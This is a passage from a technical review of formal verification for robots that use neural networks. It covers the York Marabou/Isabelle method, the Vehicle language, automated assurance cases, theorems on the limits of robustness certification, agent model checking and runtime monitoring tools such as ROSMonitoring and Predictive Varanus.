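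Neither paper gives Marabou's run time or describes a failed proof. When a check fails, Marabou returns the input that caused the failure, and the researchers suggest adding that input to the training data and retraining the network.

The network is so small that the example is a test of the method's logic and tells us little about its reach. For almost all inputs between 0 and 1, neither of the two $\max$ functions has any effect, and the whole network reduces to

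$$y \approx 0.915x_1 + 0.099x_2 - 0.014$$

Marabou was in effect comparing two linear formulas, which a person could do on paper. The theorems hold for networks of any size, but checking quickly gets harder as the number of inputs grows. At 100 intervals per input, a controller with six inputs would need a trillion pieces.

The error bound of 0.085 is 8.5% of the scaled range, but the proof does not show that a Segway with an error that large would stay upright. That depends on the motors, the rider and the ground, which the RoboChart model does not describe. Other researchers model the physics with hybrid automata, which combine a program's states with equations for continuous motion. According to the 2025 paper, these models usually put the robot, its surroundings and its software into a single automaton, with each network inside one state. Researchers can use them to check whether the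 Segway would fall over, but they give less detail about how the software's parts communicate.

In a 2024 talk, Attala and colleagues said that many robots use neural networks for particular tasks and keep conventional controllers for planning and safety-critical operations. For such robots, a proof that covers the communication between the networks and the controllers is useful even if it leaves out the physics.

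### What the 2025 paper automated

In 2023 the researchers wrote out the network's CSP meaning by hand. The 2025 paper adds network blocks to RoboTool, which checks each block for errors, such as a mismatch between the number of weights and the number of nodes. Ten rules then translate the block into Circus, a language that combines CSP with a notation for data, and a second program converts the result into a form that Isabelle accepts.

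The paper's new model also includes scaling as part of the controller, which the 2023 model did not. Engineers usually train networks on inputs scaled to a standard range such as 0 to 1, so the software has to convert each sensor reading before passing it to the network and convert the network's output back afterwards. A mistake in either conversion could make the controller dangerous even if the network is correct.

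Some of the work remains manual. The last translation, into the logic Isabelle uses for proofs, was still in progress in 2025, and the user has to choose $\epsilon$ and divide up the input range. Isabelle doesn't recheck Marabou's answers. Marabou can produce a certificate for each answer, and the researchers describe how Isabelle might reconstruct the proof from it, but they leave this for future work.

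The method needs fixed weights, so engineers must rerun the Marabou checks whenever they retrain the network. The proofs about the conventional controller and the surrounding software remain valid, which saves work if the network is updated often. The method does not cover robots that keep learning while they work, and Attala lists this case as future work.

### Vehicle and the gap between problem and network

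A separately funded line of research starts from the property rather than from an existing controller. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes Vehicle, a language for specifying neural networks. A standard example in this field is a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. One requirement is that it must not report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

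Engineers state such a requirement in terms of distances and angles, but the network works on lists of scaled numbers that have no obvious meaning. The paper calls this mismatch the *embedding gap*. To bridge it, the paper splits the proof into three statements. Let $f$ be the network, $e$ the conversion of real quantities into network inputs, $u$ the conversion of outputs back, and $s$ the program that uses the result:

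$$\Xi(f)$$
$$\forall g:\; \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)$$
$$\forall h:\; \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$$

The first is that the network has some property $\Xi$, stated in its own scaled numbers. The second is that any network with that property, once wrapped in the conversions, has a property $\Phi$, stated in real quantities. The third is that any component with property $\Phi$ makes the whole program satisfy its requirement $\Psi$.

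The York method has the same structure. Marabou handles the first statement, the scaling in the 2025 model corresponds to $e$ and $u$, and Isabelle handles the surrounding software. The method differs mainly in what the user has to provide.

| | York method | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A conventional controller in RoboChart and a tolerance | Any property the user can write in the language, plus the two conversions |
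| Automated | Checking the diagram; translating it and the network into Circus | Producing queries for Marabou, a training objective, and a statement for the proof assistant Agda |
| Left to the user | Isolating a memoryless controller; dividing the input range; the last translation into Isabelle's logic | Finding the right property; proving in Agda that the program around the network is correct |

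Vehicle is more flexible because it doesn't need an older controller to imitate and can use the same specification for both training and verification. The York method helps more with the software around the network, because RoboChart already gives a mathematical meaning to parallel parts that exchange events. A Vehicle user has to build that part in Agda.

Easier proofs of ordinary code would help with the third statement, but somebody would still have to decide what $\Phi$ should be for the learned part.

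Both methods also ignore rounding. Marabou analyses a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the robot's computer rounds every result. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who found inputs at which the rounded network breaks a property that a verifier had proved for the exact one. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which can vary on graphics processors. These differences hardly matter for the Segway. When Attala ran versions of its network in Java, C++ and Python on 30,000 inputs, the outputs differed by at most one millionth, far less than 0.085. But a network with millions of weights accumulates many more rounding errors.

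### Proofs as evidence in an assurance case

A regulator needs more than a proof to decide whether a robot may operate. In many safety-critical industries, developers submit an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "the robot is acceptably safe" into smaller claims, each with evidence. Keeping this evidence up to date is laborious because any change to the software can make earlier results obsolete.

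In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate much of this for RoboChart models. An engineer first rewrites each requirement using one of nine templates. For example, a robot that looks for dangerous gas must drop a flag after finding some. This requirement becomes "When *stop* occurs, *flag* shall also be seen", where *stop* is the event that signals the gas. A program turns this sentence into a formal statement and passes it to a suitable tool: FDR for events and deadlines, PRISM for probabilities, or Isabelle for proving that the software never gets stuck. Another program then replaces the old verdict in the assurance case with the new one, whether the check succeeded or failed.

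The gas robot also shows why engineers need to know what a template means. FDR checks the flag requirement by comparing traces, which rules out any other behaviour between the alarm and the flag. A robot that froze after the alarm would also pass, because it does nothing forbidden, so the separate requirement that the robot never deadlocks is needed to exclude that case.

The researchers tried the method on a mail robot, a painting robot, an underwater vehicle and a maintenance robot. Writing the formal statements took between 39 and 580 milliseconds per robot, and producing the evidence took 56 to 112 milliseconds. Verification took longer, with one PRISM check of about 644,000 states taking 40 to 44 seconds. The models are modest in size, and the largest has 25 states and 35 transitions in its diagram.

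People still have to fit the requirements to the templates, and if a check fails, they have to go back to the individual tool to find out why. Yan and colleagues also expect an engineer to review the finished case before it goes to a certification authority.

The templates cover the order of events, deadlines, deadlock and similar faults, and probabilities. None covers a numerical tolerance like the Segway's. The method uses Isabelle only to check for deadlock. The York researchers would need a new template and a way to import Marabou's results before they could use a conformance proof for a neural network as evidence. The assurance case would also need a separate argument that the tolerance is small enough for the physical robot.

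## The limits of certification and the problem of systems that change, 2021 to 2026

The York method doesn't cover fire detectors, which have no older controller to serve as a specification. Developers train a fire detector on labelled images and test it on images they held back. They may also check its *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For a given image, a tool can sometimes certify that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer.

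Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, proved two limits on this approach. A network can be right on all the available data and still be fragile, and a network that is robust on all the available data can fail on the next sample. The node's grant partly funded the work, through Ivan Tyukin of King's College London.

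### The instability theorem

The theorem concerns networks that sort inputs into two classes. For some sources of data, there is a network that makes no mistakes on the training or test data, yet tiny changes to the inputs flip its answer on nearly half of them. A second network with the same layers and nodes also makes no mistakes and is robust on all of the data, so training based only on errors can't distinguish them.

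The proof is geometric and, in two dimensions, uses a square whose corners touch a circle and a slightly larger square around it. Parts of the circle still bulge out beyond the larger square. Half the data lie at the corners of the smaller square and belong to class 1. The rest lie on the bulges and belong to class 0.

The unstable network's boundary exactly follows the small square. The network classifies the corners correctly, but a small move from a corner usually leaves the square and flips the answer, because only a quarter of the directions lead inside. With $n$ inputs, the square becomes a cube with $2^n$ corners, and only one in $2^n$ directions leads inside. The robust network's boundary is halfway between the two cubes, so small moves don't change the answer.

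Let $M$ be the number of training and test samples together, and let $q$ be any number between 0 and 1/2, which allows for chance in how many samples come from each class. With probability at least

$$1 - e^{-2q^2M}$$

the first network is unstable on at least $(\tfrac12 - q)M$ samples, rounded down. For each of these, a small random change flips the answer with probability at least $1 - 1/2^n$. This holds however small the change is.

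With 10,000 samples, $q = 0.05$ and 10 inputs, the exponent is $-50$, so the guarantee fails with a probability of at most about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. At least 4,500 samples are unstable, and a random change flips each of them with a probability of at least 99.9%. The same change also flips many samples at once. In this example, a small random change moves one of the 1,024 corners into the cube and all the others out of it.

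An earlier theorem by Bastounis and others had shown that a stable network exists, but possibly with a different architecture. In the new theorem, the stable network has the same architecture as the unstable one, and its weights and biases can be as close to the unstable network's as one likes. However, the proof brings them closer only by multiplying all the weights and biases by a small number, which doesn't affect the answers because the last step only checks whether a sum is negative. The relative difference stays the same. For example, if the larger cube is twice the width of the smaller one, the robust ReLU network's biases are always 50% larger than the unstable network's.

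### Why a certificate may not cover the next sample

The robust network has a weakness of its own. Suppose the source of data is slightly different, and $k$ of the corners lie exactly on the robust network's boundary. Each sample has a probability of $k/2^{n+1}$ of being one of them, so all $M$ available samples are robust with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{2^{n+1}}\right)^M$$

If one corner of the input space is unstable, the chance that 10,000 samples all miss it is 0.8% with 10 inputs but 99.5% with 20. With 20 inputs, a developer could almost certainly certify every available sample, and the next one would still have a 1 in 2.1 million chance of being unstable. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that reducing this risk requires data sets that grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

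This part of the theorem is close to an ordinary limit of sampling. If 10,000 independent samples are all robust, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 future samples will be unstable. Whether that is enough depends on the use. With a sensor that takes 30 readings a second, a 1 in 2.1 million case would occur about every 19 hours if the readings were independent. Leahy and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with accident rates, because collecting enough road data to show fewer than one accident per million hours would mean running unverified vehicles for a long time.

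The calculation also assumes that future data come from the same source. The theorem shows that the robust network can be unstable on nearly half the data from a different source, while still classifying them correctly. This is probably the bigger concern for a robot that moves to a new building.

### How far the theorem reaches

Regularisation, a common remedy for fragile networks that keeps the weights small or limits how fast the output can change, doesn't help here. A small multiplier can make the sum before the last step change arbitrarily slowly, but the last step still turns that sum into 0 or 1 at the same boundary.

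Bastounis and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising. It adds altered copies of each sample to the training data, and copies of a corner would expose the fault. However, the developer would have to ensure that no nearby point causes trouble, which can take an overwhelming amount of computing when there are many inputs.

The theorem relies on specially constructed data. In the example with 10 inputs, about half of the 10,000 samples are copies of 1,024 points. Researchers have found fragile networks in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that real images resemble the corners of a cube, or that training would find the unstable network rather than the robust one. The theorem covers ReLU and similar functions but not the smooth sigmoid functions that some networks use.

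The result also applies to learning from average error alone, with no assumptions about where the data come from. It doesn't rule out a proof over a whole input region for one trained network, like the York proof for the Segway, because such a proof doesn't depend on which samples are drawn. A solver that searched the region around a corner would find the unstable network's fault. But proving that a network is right throughout a region requires a specification, which a fire detector lacks.

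### What should count as correct

In September 2021, researchers from across the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme held a workshop on how to write specifications for such systems. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) describes ten challenges that came out of it. Mousavi was a co-author, and the node's grant helped fund the work.

Some challenges arise because people change. A powered mobility device for a child with disabilities should give different help as the child's skills develop, so a device that still behaves as it did on the first day may no longer be giving the right help.

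Other problems come from assumptions that nobody wrote down. Suppose engineers use a program to construct a controller that guarantees a warehouse robot will never hit a wall. The program reports that no such controller exists, because the specification doesn't rule out walls that move and hit the robot. Adding the assumption that walls stay still fixes this. A person would have taken that for granted, and it's hard to find all such gaps in advance.

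*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with regulations. Most certification processes assume that engineers can settle the requirements before the system goes into operation. Abeywickrama and colleagues call for certification that continues while the system runs. They list six standards and regulations for aircraft and drones, none of which covers the learned controllers that researchers are developing for uncertain conditions.

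The workshop paper raises these problems but does not solve them, and deliberately leaves the formal side for later. *Trustworthiness by design* (Moreau and Mousavi, 2024) repeats the workshop paper's conclusion that checks at design time only partly solve the problem for systems that learn. To narrow the problem, Node members worked on keeping the important decisions out of the learned parts and on monitoring the robot as it runs.

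### Checking an agent's decisions

The Manchester group puts high-level decisions in a *rational agent*, a program organised around explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A neural network may still recognise objects, but it only supplies beliefs such as "there is a fire ahead", and the agent decides what to do.

Fisher and colleagues use a speeding car to illustrate why the reasons for a decision matter. The car may be wrong about the speed limit, or it may have concluded that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. The two cases look the same from outside but call for different responses.

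The group checks agents with a tool called MCAPL, which *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) used seven years before the node began. MCAPL combines a toolkit for running agent languages in Java with a model checker called AJPF, according to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). Most model checkers search a separate model of a program, but AJPF searches the possible executions of the program itself, so nobody has to show that a model matches the code. If the surroundings are also a Java program, AJPF can check the two together, according to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015).

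*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives a simple example of a property to check:

$$F\;B(\text{robot},\ \text{at goal})$$

Here $F$ means "eventually" and $B$ means "believes", so the robot must eventually believe that it has reached its goal. AJPF checks this before the mission, on the same code the robot will run, so the check doesn't slow the robot down. If the check succeeds, the robot will reach this belief in every execution, provided the assumptions about its surroundings hold.

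The property doesn't require the belief to be true. If a learned component misjudges the robot's position, the agent may believe it has arrived while the robot is in the wrong room, and the property still holds. Retraining that component leaves the proof about the agent valid but may make the agent's beliefs less accurate, so somebody has to check their accuracy separately.

### Monitoring robots as they run

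A monitor can check a robot's behaviour whether it comes from rules or from training. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024), which was not node work, describes a trade-off in monitoring, which gives precise information about what a system did but covers only the executions that happened.

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages over channels called topics. ROSMonitoring checks these messages against a formal specification. Angelo Ferrando, Fisher and others published ROSMonitoring in September 2020, two months before the node started.

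Farrell and colleagues describe the use of ROSMonitoring in a robotics competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the competition's simulated warehouse, a robot hangs from a ceiling gantry and a human operator works nearby. The researchers took limits on the distance between the robot and the operator from standards for robots that work with people, and ROSMonitoring checked whether the robot kept to those limits.

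Such a monitor can report any breach that shows up in the messages during a run, but it can't detect one if the reported positions are wrong. Unless the limit includes a safety margin, the robot is already too close when the alert comes. If a message arrives late, the monitor may also compare positions from different moments. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) addresses this by restoring the order in which the robot's programs published the messages, provided the messages on each topic arrive in sequence. When the paper came out, this feature worked only with the older version of ROS.

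There is also some evidence from hardware. In the space-debris project, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps an object, then deliberately introduced faults, which the monitors detected.

A system that detects a fault also needs a way to respond to it. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect this, but it can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Engineers have to design and verify that response separately.

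### Predicting the outcome of a mission

Some later work tries to give earlier warnings. *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (2020) introduced Varanus, a tool that checks whether a robot's trace is a valid trace of a CSP model. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, September 2026) also used the same model to look ahead.

After each event, the tool first checks the trace so far against the model. If the trace is valid, the tool considers every future the model still allows and compares it with a requirement, such as "the rover eventually completes its mission". There are four possible verdicts:

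- *Rejected*: the trace has broken the model.
- *True*: every remaining future meets the requirement.
- *False*: no remaining future meets it.
- *Undecided*: some futures meet it and others don't.

The test case is a rover that measures radiation at five points in a simulated nuclear waste store. It carries on after a green reading, but must return to the entrance and abort after an orange or red one. The table compares the event at which the tool reached a verdict with the event that would have made the outcome explicit anyway.

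| Situation | Requirement | Verdict | Known at event | Explicit at event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings green | Visit all five points | True | 17 | 25 |
| All readings green | Complete the mission | True | 25 | 25 |
| Red reading | Complete the mission | False | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading | Abort after a hazard | True | 10 | 11 |

A warning two events early could give an operator time to plan another mission. Monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event on average for the rover, but the time rises steeply with the size of the model. For an artificial, densely connected model with 200 states, preparation took about six and a half minutes and each event about 0.7 seconds. Nearly all of that time went into prediction, and the plain check against the model stayed below a millisecond.

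The predictions assume that the rover behaves as the model describes, so the tool can't predict a broken wheel or a faulty sensor. It also can't distinguish a harmful change from a useful one. If a robot learned a better route that its model didn't include, the tool would reject the route until somebody updated the model.

Ferrando and colleagues have personal links to the node, but their paper is best treated as later work rather than a result of the node. Pedro Ribeiro works at York and wrote a 2024 paper on the firefighting drone with Mousavi, Cavalcanti, Dennis and others. Ferrando, now at Modena, developed ROSMonitoring with Fisher. Matt Luckcuck, at Nottingham, has also published with Fisher and Dennis.

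### Open problems in 2024 and 2026

Two papers that node members contributed to list what the field still can't do. Leahy and colleagues published theirs in November 2024. The report by Farrell and colleagues appeared in June 2026, but it comes from a workshop held in June 2024, so it is a weaker guide to progress between the two dates than its publication date suggests. Fisher, Dennis and Brian Logan contributed to both papers, so where the papers agree, they don't independently confirm each other.

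Papers by Leahy and colleagues and by Farrell and colleagues both treat change after deployment as an unsolved problem. If a robot learns from experience or moves to new surroundings, earlier proofs and tests may no longer apply. Leahy and colleagues want the system to work out how far a change has weakened its verification and to warn its users. More ambitiously, it might run new tests and update the verification on its own, but then somebody would have to verify the part that does this. Farrell and colleagues emphasise design more. They recommend building systems so that engineers can verify the parts separately and redo only the work that a change affects. They add that requirements may change, as laws and social attitudes do.

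The two differ more on neural networks. Leahy and colleagues treat verifying AI as a partly separate subject and leave it mostly to others, but they describe verifying the decisions of systems that contain opaque AI as unsolved. The AI components may be huge and keep changing, and assumptions about their data will very likely be wrong. Farrell and colleagues report progress in analysing networks in isolation. They see the open problem as turning those results into guarantees about a whole system, which the York method does for one small controller. They also ask how to combine evidence from several techniques and how to be sure that the techniques are all checking the same property.

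Leahy and colleagues put their recommendations in order but decline to give dates, while Farrell and colleagues offer rough estimates. They expect shared benchmark cases and standard terminology within 10 years, and languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees in 10 to 20 years. They expect systems that monitor and verify themselves, and certified systems that combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, to take more than 20 years.
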